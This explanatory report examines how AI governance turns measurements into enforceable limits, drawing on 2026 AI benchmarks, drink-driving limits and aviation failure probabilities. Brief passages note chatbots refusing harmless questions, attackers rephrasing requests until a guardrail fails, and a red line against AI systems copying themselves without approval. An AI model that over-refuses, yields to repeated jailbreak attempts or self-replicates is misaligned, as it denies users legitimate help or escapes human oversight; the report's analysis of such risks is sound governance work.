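# Metrics and red lines in AI governance: when does a measurement become an enforceable limit?

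## What metrics, thresholds, red lines and guardrails are

In AI governance, a metric is a defined way of measuring an AI system, such as its error rate on a test or the share of dangerous requests that it refuses. It becomes a means of control only when a legislature, a regulator or a company picks a value and decides what happens to systems on the wrong side of it. Governments have long done this with alcohol in drivers' blood and pollutants in car exhaust. Since about 2023, governments and AI developers have been trying to do it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They have found it hard, partly because the measurements are poor and partly because even a good measurement doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

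People use these terms loosely. In this report, a threshold is a point on a metric, set in advance, beyond which someone must take a stated action. The action can be as mild as running more tests or telling a regulator. One example is a duty to tighten security once a model passes a certain score on a hacking test. A limit is a threshold that nobody may cross without a consequence, such as a fine or a recall. A red line rules out a use, behaviour or capability whatever its benefits or safeguards, as with a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval.

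A guardrail is a safeguard that restrains a system in use, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, a restriction on who gets access, or a requirement that a person approve a payment before an AI agent sends it. Politicians often use "guardrails" for any rule about AI, but the narrow sense is useful. Engineers build a guardrail, testers use a metric to find out how often it fails, and somebody else has to decide how much failure to allow. The risk that remains with the guardrail in place is called the residual risk.

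### Two measurements from 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. For the same five models, this estimate averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

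Some of that drop comes from compounding. If every try were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would be right 16 times in a row with probability 0.978^16, or about 70%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that single-try score but was right on all 16 tries 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. A hospital buying a "98% accurate" system would therefore want to know whether its errors fall mostly on a few questions or occur at random.

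Kelly and colleagues set no pass mark, and it is hard to see how one mark could suit every use. Comparison with people does not supply one either. Human volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt. The best models appear to do better than that on one attempt, but they still fail about one question family in seven when they have to be right every time. Nobody ran the 16-try version on humans, and the researchers picked questions that some model had already failed, so none of these figures is an everyday error rate. The metric also involves a judgement, because Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure on the ground that models should not refuse harmless questions. Without that choice, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, would score 67.4% on the strict measure instead of 63.0%.

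The other measurement concerns a dangerous capability, hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with much more training. Hacking skill had risen with that training, though nobody had set out to teach it, and Moonshot removed security-related material from the training data before the release. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company measured the effect of the removal. The model receives the source code and compiled version of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and has three attempts to make the machine run code that the model chooses. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version.

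Whether 81% looks low depends on the comparison. It looks like progress next to 90.5%, but *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores from the same in-house test. Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, which makes 81% look like a steep rise, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which makes it look ordinary. Moonshot did not want freely downloadable models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it judged that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a threshold of a sort, but it rises whenever a closed laboratory releases a model that is better at hacking.

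Moonshot changed what the model had learned, which strictly speaking is not a guardrail. It did so because a company can put a filter around a model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter off.

The same gap between measuring and judging applies to guardrails proper. If a chatbot refuses 99.9% of 10 million harmful requests, it still answers 10,000 of them. To bring the expected number of failures below one, it would have to refuse more than 99.99999%. An attacker needs only one failure and can keep trying. If every rephrased attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a determined user would have an even chance of getting through after about 700 attempts.

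A count of 10,000 doesn't show how serious the harm is either, because 10,000 answers about picking bicycle locks are a nuisance, while one answer about growing a pathogen could be a catastrophe if given to someone able to use it.

### Why "acceptable" is a value judgement

People who regulate risk traditionally call the missing step "how safe is safe enough?" The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD put this question to experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries at the AI Action Summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the participants acknowledged that thresholds are full of value judgements and that expressing them as probabilities can hide this. For example, somebody had to decide that one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours was safe enough for aviation, even though the figure looks like a scientific finding.

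In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths that society already tolerated from various activities with the benefits people drew from them, and proposed using the pattern to decide how much risk a new technology should be allowed to impose. Economists call this method revealed preference. In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's work, Otway and Cohen (1975) mention psychological surveys as another way to find out what risks people will accept. Both methods describe what people accept, but a regulator still has to decide whether to hold a new technology to that level, since people may tolerate road deaths, for example, because nobody has offered them a cheap alternative.

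In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) treated decisions about acceptable risk as an essential step in managing technology. Fischhoff (1994) later argued in *Acceptable Risk* that this step is difficult because nobody accepts a risk in isolation. People choose among courses of action, and risk is only one feature of each. A driver overtakes a slow car to save time, or delays the trip home until well after the bars have closed because waiting is little trouble. A risk that is tolerable in one setting can be outrageous in another, even when its size is the same.

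It also matters who bears the risk. Fischhoff gives the example of a rule that caps the lifetime risk of death for someone living at the boundary of a chemical plant at one in a million. The rule treats a middle-aged worker who chose to live there for the cheap rent and short commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the plant arrived. He proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, which is a much stricter test than requiring total benefits to exceed total risks. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have trouble passing it. Moonshot is probably right that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that nobody has reviewed for years, but a clinic that has never used the model could still lose its patient records to an attacker who does.

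### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

Someone has to make the value judgement, either once in advance for everybody or afresh in each case. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow published the best-known economic analysis of this choice in 1992. A legislature can forbid driving above 55 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving at an excessive speed and leave a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. (Lawyers call the second kind of law a "standard", which is unrelated to the technical standards that engineering bodies publish.) The fixed rule takes more work to write, because somebody must choose the right number beforehand, but less work to apply, because the police need only a radar gun and drivers can see from the dashboard whether they are breaking the law. Kaplow concluded that fixed rules are better where similar conduct is frequent, and case-by-case judgement is better where cases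 are rare and unlike one another.

Fischhoff saw the same attractions in a fixed level of acceptable risk. It gives designers a clear target, lets the public see how well the agency is protecting them without learning the engineering, and lets the agency's technical staff check compliance mechanically, without settling an ethical question every time.

A fixed limit doesn't suit every case. A driver doing 60 on an empty road in good weather breaks the speed limit but endangers almost nobody, while a driver doing 54 in thick fog obeys it despite the danger. Kaplow pointed out that this is partly a fault of simple rules rather than rules in general, since a legislature could add provisions for fog, lorries and night-time, though each addition would make the rules harder to write and learn. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced the same problem in the 1980s, when a court case about vinyl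 chloride, an industrial chemical, led it to look for an acceptable level of risk. It surveyed the health risks Americans face and the standards various institutions had adopted, and found no fixed level that would be acceptable in all cases.

Frontier AI seems to fall on both sides of Kaplow's divide. A popular chatbot receives the same sorts of dangerous request repeatedly, which favours fixed rules for its guardrails. New frontier models are released much less often, and each can do things its predecessors could not, which favours judgement. Another argument for setting limits in advance has little to do with cost. A company that has spent heavily on training a model is badly placed to decide calmly, a week before launch, how much risk other people should bear.

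### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities relied on them for control. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

When a regulator cares about something hard to measure, such as how dangerous an AI model is, it may instead measure something easier that usually goes along with it, such as the amount of computation used in training. The two move together as long as developers have no reason to care about the number. Once the regulator attaches duties to the number, developers look for the easiest way to stay under it, which may well lower the number without reducing the danger. Engineers also keep finding ways to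 get the same ability out of less computation, so a model can fall below the threshold without anyone intending to evade it.

Test scores have the same weakness. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or on very similar ones, so Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Suppose a government had set a limit of 80% on Moonshot's hacking test. Moonshot would have needed to lose just over one more point to comply. It could have done this by removing training data about the particular programs in the test, which would have lowered the score more than the model's hacking ability.

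I think most regulators would say that Goodhart's law, though sometimes used to argue against any limits, doesn't justify having none, because companies also compete on published scores that no law mentions.

Outsiders should run the tests, some of the questions should stay secret, and no decision should depend on one number alone.

### What 166 experts thought

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts to rate 98 statements about AI thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. At the start of the questionnaire, the researchers defined a threshold as a predefined point above which additional safeguards become necessary, and distinguished four main types.

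| Type of threshold | What defines it | Average support for having it | Best-supported response to crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Examine the system further before deployment (1.49) |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, together with adequate safeguards | 1.13 | Add safeguards (1.23) |
| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Notify the company's board (1.38) |
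| Training compute threshold | Computing resources that go into training | 0.28 | Carry out more risk assessments (0.97) |

None of these definitions is universally accepted, as Schuett and colleagues point out. Some people use "capability threshold" for the capability alone and regard the safeguards as a response to crossing it. The survey's red lines cover only what a model can do, whereas lawmakers and campaigners also set them for uses and behaviour.

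The respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54) and that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements) and disagreed mildly with letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They favored panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Most also accepted that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law (1.20).

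Survey respondents' answers varied most on whether to define any thresholds by training compute. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also much less supportive of having to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

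Respondents gave an average score of 0.00 when asked whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk. The same experts wanted enforceable thresholds but would not commit to ones that apply automatically. They were more willing to be strict about red lines, where a pause in development and deployment scored 1.27, perhaps because a red line does not require anyone to calculate a probability.

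These are opinions from late 2024, and most of the invitations went to members of the OECD's own expert network. More importantly, the questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues concede that its wording may have implied that they are, and some participants expressed doubt in the comment boxes.

### The case for metrics and disclosure alone

Those doubters can reasonably argue that governments should require good measurements and their publication, but set no limits. Customers can then avoid unreliable models, insurers can charge more for dangerous ones, and journalists and courts can deal with the worst cases. Nobody has to defend an arbitrary number or keep an old one when the technology changes. Companies also have less reason to game a score if it carries no penalty. Moonshot's announcement is a good example of this approach, because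 the company published scores with and without the safety measure even though no limit required it to reach a particular score. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to report the same comparison.

Disclosure depends on readers who are able and willing to act on it. A customer choosing a coding assistant may regard strong hacking skills as a bonus, and the people at risk from those skills are not customers. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a later response to the disclosure cannot undo the release. New York City's bias audits for hiring software provide some evidence of how far disclosure changes conduct without a limit behind it.

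### Five questions to ask of any limit

The official description of a limit often omits the details that determine whether it adds anything to a measurement. Five questions can reveal these details, and the questions apply equally to a breathalyser and a law on AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro provides one example of possible answers.

1. What do people measure? It may be the harm itself or a stand-in for it, and Goodhart's law is a bigger worry with a stand-in. Moonshot measured success at exploiting known flaws, which stands in for the damage that attackers could do.
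2. Who set the line, and how? A legislature may have voted on it after public argument, or engineers may have taken whatever was achievable at the time. Moonshot chose its own line, by reference to its competitors' products.
3. Who checks? The choice ranges from the company itself to an inspector with legal powers. Moonshot ran its own test, and outsiders had no way to verify the comparison with closed models on which its decision rested.
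4. What follows a breach? There may be an automatic penalty, an investigation, a duty to report, or nothing. Had K3.1 Pro come out ahead of the closed models, only Moonshot's own policy would have stood in the way of a release.
5. What changed in practice? A limit can save lives, or it can produce paperwork and better-looking test results. Moonshot's removal of training data took 9.5 points off a score, and nobody has yet shown whether it prevented a single attack.

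## Blood alcohol limits for drivers

The offence of being drunk in charge of a vehicle is older than the motor car. To convict, a court had to decide from the testimony of police officers, doctors or bystanders whether the driver had been drunk. According to *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, a review of European experience, the offence was hard to enforce. It also missed much of the danger, because many drivers who have been drinking are nowhere near drunk, and researchers had shown by 1960 that modest amounts of alcohol make people worse at driving.

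The alternative is to forbid driving above a fixed blood alcohol concentration, whether or not the driver seems impaired, so that a prosecutor has to prove only what the test showed. Norway did this in 1936 and Britain in 1967, according to *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018). Limits are usually given in grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, written as a percentage, so a limit of 0.08% means 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres. American states moved to such limits in stages. Indiana's 1939 law, the country's first according to *CDC Grand Rounds*, set a presumptive limit. Above 0.15%, a court presumed that the driver was impaired, but the driver could try to prove otherwise.

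Laws that set a blood alcohol limit often keep the older offence of impaired driving. Utah's statute, reprinted in *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg et al., 2022), forbids driving at 0.05% or more and separately forbids driving while too affected by drink or drugs to drive safely. A court can therefore still convict a driver at 0.04% who was weaving across the road. The statute also allows for the delay between driving and testing by applying the 0.05% limit both at the wheel and when the police take the sample, so reaching it at either time is an offence.

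### The crash-risk curve

The evidence behind these limits comes from comparing drivers who crash with drivers who don't. Robert Borkenstein and colleagues published the classic study, from Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1964. It showed that crash risk was higher even at moderate concentrations and grew rapidly from 0.10%. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) reports a more careful version from Virginia Beach. For 20 months, research teams went to crashes at all hours and asked the drivers for breath samples. A week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same time of day and asked two drivers heading in the same direction for samples. Samples came from 3,353 drivers who had crashed and 6,868 who had not. The table shows the estimated risk of crashing at each concentration, adjusted for age and sex, and some of the places that have used that concentration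 as their limit.

| Blood alcohol | Crash risk compared with a sober driver | Used as a limit by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.2 times | |
| 0.05% | 2.1 times | Scotland since 2014, Utah since 2018 |
| 0.08% | 3.9 times | Britain from 1967, all US states by 2004 |
| 0.10% | 5.6 times | Many US states from the 1960s |
| 0.15% | 12.2 times | Indiana in 1939, many US states in the 1950s |

Crash risk rises a little faster with each increase in blood alcohol, but there is no threshold at 0.08%. The risk is 3.2 times that of a sober driver at 0.07% and 4.7 times at 0.09%. A driver at 0.06% who crosses from England into Scotland starts committing an offence at the border, although the danger is the same on both sides. American legislators have moved their limit most of the way down the risk curve in 80 years, but not only because of the science. All 50 states had adopted 0.08% by 2004 because Congress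 had threatened to withhold highway money from any that refused.

Researchers also disagree about exactly how much risk rises with blood alcohol. An earlier study in California and Florida, which Thomas and colleagues cite, estimated the risk at 1.4 times the sober level at 0.05% and 2.7 times at 0.08%. A legislature willing to tolerate no more than a doubling of risk would set the limit at about 0.05% based on the Virginia Beach figures, but between 0.06% and 0.07% based on the older ones.

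Very few drivers have a blood alcohol level between 0.05% and 0.08%, the range that becomes illegal when a limit is cut from 0.08% to 0.05%. In Virginia Beach they made up 0.54% of the drivers who had crashed and 0.33% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample left out drivers too impaired to consent and included few fatal crashes, but drivers in this range were also rare in Utah's fatal crashes. In 2016 the most drunk driver was in the range in only about 5 of 259 fatal crashes there. Removing all these drivers from the road would barely change the statistics. If a lower limit has a large effect, that effect must come mostly from people who would otherwise have driven with much more alcohol in their blood.

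### Britain in 1967

Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 set a limit of 0.08% and let police demand a breath test from drivers who had crashed, broken a traffic law or given reason to suspect drinking. The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries fell sharply in the first months, with the fall concentrated on weekend nights, when people drive home from pubs. He found little change during commuting hours, when the pubs were shut. This pattern is good evidence that the Act, rather than better weather or safer cars, caused the fall.

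The improvement faded over the next few years. Ross's explanation was that publicity had led drivers to expect frequent breath tests, but they gradually learned from experience that the police tested very few people.

Ross's study can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the measurement, because the Act introduced both at once. Utah and Scotland already had breath tests and a limit of 0.08%, and changed only the number, so they are better tests of a limit's effect.

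### Utah's cut to 0.05%

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates accidents, recommended a limit of 0.05% in 2013. Utah's legislature adopted it in March 2017, by 48 votes to 26 in the House and 17 to 12 in the Senate. The limit took effect on December 30, 2018. No other state had set a limit below 0.08%.

Thomas and colleagues evaluated the change for the federal road safety agency. They compared 2016, the last full year before the vote, with 2019, the first year under the new limit. Fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8% in Utah and by 5.6% in the rest of the country. Among Utah's neighbours, the rate fell by 9.7% in Nevada and 3.8% in Colorado, but rose by 3.1% in Arizona. Thomas and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance because the numbers were too small.

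The yearly figures make the 19.8% that supporters of lower limits quote look much weaker. The counts below come from Thomas and colleagues' published data. They include fractions because the national database estimates a driver's alcohol level when none was recorded.

| Utah | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes per 100 million vehicle miles | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
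| Fatal crashes with a drinking driver | 52.8 | 53.8 | 59.1 | 46.1 |
| Other fatal crashes | 206.2 | 193.2 | 177.9 | 178.9 |

Most of the fall in the rate came before the new limit applied. Thomas and colleagues suggest that drivers changed their habits as soon as the law passed. This has some support, since the law received a lot of news coverage and 27% of drinkers surveyed in 2018 thought the limit was already 0.05%. But the fall in 2017 and 2018 was in crashes where no driver had been drinking. Crashes with a drinking driver increased, and it is hard to see how a drink-driving law could cause both changes.

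The change from 2018 to 2019 is more encouraging. Crashes with a drinking driver fell by 22% while other crashes did not fall, as one would expect if the limit worked. But the drop was 13 crashes, and with counts this small, a change that large would happen by chance about one time in five.

Thomas and colleagues also analysed monthly police data on crashes of every severity. In the first year of the new limit, the share of crash-involved drivers who tested at 0.05% or more was 22.5% lower than predicted from earlier trends. However, the police had recorded no alcohol reading for any driver in 96.5% of those crashes, and the analysis had no comparison state.

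Two later studies compared Utah with its neighbours and reached different conclusions. Li, Fell and colleagues (2026), in *Utah's Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities*, found that alcohol-related deaths fell significantly more in Utah than in the six adjoining states, while other deaths showed no such difference. The reductions extended to drivers far above the limit. The adjoining states are a better comparison than the whole country, but the study's main test uses only 2016 and 2019, so the result depends heavily on whether those were typical years.

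Portillo, Sugiarto and Willardsen (2024), in *Drink…Then Drive Away*, found only a temporary fall in crashes, mostly in those that damaged property but hurt nobody. Insurance claims did not fall, so the likely explanation is that some drivers who had been drinking stopped reporting minor crashes to the police. If so, this is an example of Goodhart's law, because the new limit improved the crash statistics without preventing the crashes. Underreporting can't explain any change in deaths, which are much harder to hide.

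The harms that opponents had predicted did not happen either. Arrests for exceeding the alcohol limit fell from 8,828 in 2016 to 8,512 in 2019, and alcohol sales and tourism kept growing.

### Scotland's cut to 0.05%

Scotland made the same change on December 5, 2014, while England and Wales stayed at 0.08%. Cooper (2020), in *Drink death and driving*, explains that this is an unusually clean experiment because attitudes to alcohol and policing differ less within the UK than among American states, and nearly all road safety law is common to the whole country. An American state that chooses a stricter limit may also already be turning against drunk driving.

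Haghpanahan and colleagues counted the crashes reported to police each week from 2013 to 2016, roughly two years on either side of the change, and divided them by traffic volumes from automatic road counters. After adjusting for the season and the existing trend, they found no change in Scotland's crash rate, with an estimated ratio of the new rate to the old of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.08). The rate in England and Wales fell over the same period, which left Scotland 7% worse by comparison. The two did not differ significantly in serious and fatal crashes. In Scotland, single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve drink, did not fall.

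The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not examine drink-driving crashes separately. British police forms record whether a driver was over the limit, but not by how much, so changing the limit also changed which drivers were recorded as over it. The researchers therefore had to use crashes of all kinds, few of which involve alcohol. In 2016 at least 6,070 crashes in the UK involved a driver over the limit, or about 4% of the yearly total in the study. Even if the new limit had prevented a quarter of such crashes in Scotland, the overall crash rate there would have fallen by about 1%, which is too small a change for the study to detect.

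Serious and fatal crashes are a fairer test, since alcohol causes a larger share of them. For these crashes, the comparison with England and Wales gives a range from an 8% fall to a 17% rise. Haghpanahan and colleagues write that their results rule out benefits as large as earlier studies had found. That is true for all crashes together but not quite for serious and fatal ones, because a study of 15 European countries by the economist Daniel Albalate found a 7.4% fall in road deaths per distance driven, which is just inside the range.

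The results from Utah and Scotland may therefore differ less than the headlines suggest. A modest fall in deaths, perhaps 4% or 5%, would fit the evidence from both.

### Did enforcement make the difference?

Haghpanahan and colleagues think the most likely reason for Scotland's result is that the authorities did too little to enforce or publicise the new limit. Scotland had no random breath testing, which lets police test any driver without grounds for suspicion, and the accompanying advertising campaign did not last. The NIHR, which funded the research, repeats this explanation in its summary, *A lower drink drive limit in Scotland is not linked to reduced road accidents*.

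Weak enforcement is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test it. The only figure Haghpanahan and colleagues give on declining enforcement is a 25% drop in breath tests by English police forces between 2011 and 2015. England was part of the comparison group, where crashes fell. If fewer breath tests had made English roads more dangerous, Scotland would have looked better by comparison.

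Albalate's European study provides better support. After he adjusted for random breath testing, the 7.4% fall shrank to 4.3% and was no longer statistically significant, so countries with lower limits probably owed part of their success to checking drivers more often. In Australia, however, lower limits seem to have had some effect even without random testing. When New South Wales and Queensland cut their limits from 0.08% to 0.05% in the early 1980s, before either state had introduced random testing, fatal crashes fell by 8% and 18% respectively. Random testing later accounted for most of the decline in Australia's alcohol-related deaths and injuries.

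Utah partly fits the enforcement explanation. The state ran no special crackdown and told drivers to expect "business as usual", but police overtime hours spent on impaired driving rose from 21,795 in 2016 to 33,670 in the 2019 financial year. State officials said that the increase was not directly related to the new limit, but it makes the effect of the limit hard to separate from that of the extra policing.

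Utah's limit then stayed the same while enforcement changed. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) lists 27 deaths in 2019 in crashes with a driver at or above 0.05%. That is almost certainly too low, since police did not have to record alcohol readings on crash reports until 2020, and the national database lists 43. The state then counted 48 deaths in 2020, 61 in 2021 and 67 in 2022. Over the same years, overtime shifts against impaired driving fell from 6,229 to 4,047. In 2023 the shifts rose to 5,141 and deaths fell to 47. Five years of data that include a pandemic cannot prove that the shifts saved lives, but they show that deaths can rise while a strict limit remains law.

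KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country* reports that only 6% of Utah's impaired-driving arrests in 2024 were of people between the old limit and the new one, and that the average reading was 0.15%. If the new limit works, it probably does so by changing what people do before they drive. In a 2019 survey, 22% of Utah's drinkers said they had changed their behaviour because of the new law, most often by arranging a way home in advance. People who make such plans must believe they might be caught, and Ross thought the British law had lost its force because drivers stopped believing this.

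### The British debate over a lower limit

Supporters of a lower limit in England and Wales can cite a 2017 meta-analysis by James Fell and Michael Scherer, which estimated that a 0.05% limit cuts fatal alcohol-related crashes by 11%. The meta-analysis predates the Scottish and Utah results, and Haghpanahan and colleagues criticise much of the older research for lacking comparison groups or confusing the effect of the limit with that of random testing. A limit below 0.05% may add little. *Not a Sip* (Ramasco, 2025) found no sizeable fall in deaths or significant change in drinking under zero-tolerance laws.

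Deaths and serious injuries from drink-driving in Britain have reached a record low, but progress is slowing, and road safety experts want both tougher laws and stronger enforcement (Salisbury, 2026, *Drink-Drive deaths fall to historic low but progress is slowing*). In an opinion piece for the pub trade, *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads*, Irving (2026) argues that a lower limit would damage rural pubs, and that better enforcement and harsher penalties would do more for safety.

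Irving has a point about enforcement, but a government could both lower the limit and test more drivers, so the point doesn't justify keeping the limit at 0.08%. Haghpanahan and colleagues found that alcohol sales in Scotland's bars and restaurants fell by 0.7% after the change. That average loss is small, but because it includes Glasgow, it is weak evidence of how the change affected a village pub with no bus home.

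## Accident probability limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the probability that an airliner's controls will fail or a reactor's core will melt. These probabilities can't be measured directly, as a driver's blood alcohol can, because the accidents are too rare to count. Companies have to calculate them instead, so a mistake in the calculation can hide a breach of the limit.

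### Where "one in a billion" comes from

In civil aviation, a system failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. British regulators arrived at this figure through their work on Concorde in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the US, adopted it in 1982. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how it was derived.

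The British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or 10^-7 per hour, and reasoned that Concorde should do better than that. At first this was a cap on all catastrophic system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

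10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

All three inputs were rough, and the first contained the value judgement, because regulators treated the accident rate at the time as the most that passengers should have to accept, much as Starr would have recommended.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to extend the figure from airliners such as Concorde to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. A small aircraft may have far fewer than 100 ways to fail catastrophically. If so, applying the same figure to each one would give it a stricter limit on the total probability of catastrophic failure than an airliner has.

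In the FAA's guidance, the maximum allowed probability falls as the consequences get worse, and one in a billion is the strictest limit. The full scale follows.

| Severity | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | No requirement | No requirement |
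| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or capabilities | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or capabilities | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins or capabilities | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too distressed or overworked to be reliable | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
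| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the rule, defines an "extremely improbable" failure without using a number, as one that nobody expects to happen in the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. The per-hour figures appear only in guidance and are approximate, so the FAA may accept a calculated 3 in a billion as "on the order of" 1 in a billion.

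For a large fleet, the verbal standard is stricter than the numerical one. Suppose 5,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 450 million hours in all. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have a 36% chance of happening at least once. If all 100 of the assumed failures were that likely, the fleet would lose about 45 aircraft. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

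The 2024 revision added to the US rule the "hazardous" level that European regulators had used for decades. It also tightened the treatment of latent failures, such as a backup that has stopped working without anyone noticing. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that adding more protection is impractical. It must also show that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and that with one of them already present, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per hour. Multiplying these two figures gives 1 in 100 million per hour, which is ten times the limit for catastrophic failures, so the manufacturer must achieve a lower figure for at least one of them.

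In 2010, an advisory group that included industry recommended consistent rules on latent failures, but Europe adopted them only in 2020 and the US only in 2024. The FAA had proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit much more widely, but the avionics company Garmin objected that this could be burdensome, and the FAA moved the wider version into its guidance.

### Showing compliance without a test

A manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without seeing a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens no more than once in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability from failures they can observe.

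An applicant for FAA approval first lists what each system does, works out what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing, and assigns each failure a severity from the table. Engineers call this a functional hazard assessment. The severity determines how improbable the failure must be and how much analysis the applicant has to do.

For the worst failures, engineers usually do both a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work out what happens if each part breaks, and a fault tree, in which they work back from the disaster to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. They then fill in failure rates from tests and service records. For example, if two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit.

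Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If both computers draw on one power supply that fails once in 10 million hours, the risk of losing both is about a thousand times higher and far over the limit. Partly for this reason, the FAA doesn't rely on multiplication alone. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and designers must assume that any one component will fail, however reliable it is. The FAA treats several failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

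Some causes of accidents don't have a usable failure rate. Complex software can be in too many states to test exhaustively, so the FAA accepts evidence that developers specified, checked and corrected it with rigour matched to how severe a malfunction would be. The FAA also considers numerical estimates of pilots' mistakes infeasible. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond satisfactorily. Boeing relied heavily on pilots' responses in its analysis of the 737 MAX.

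### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had added MCAS to satisfy a different safety rule. In its review, the FAA (2020) explains that the MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they would have made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, whenever the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

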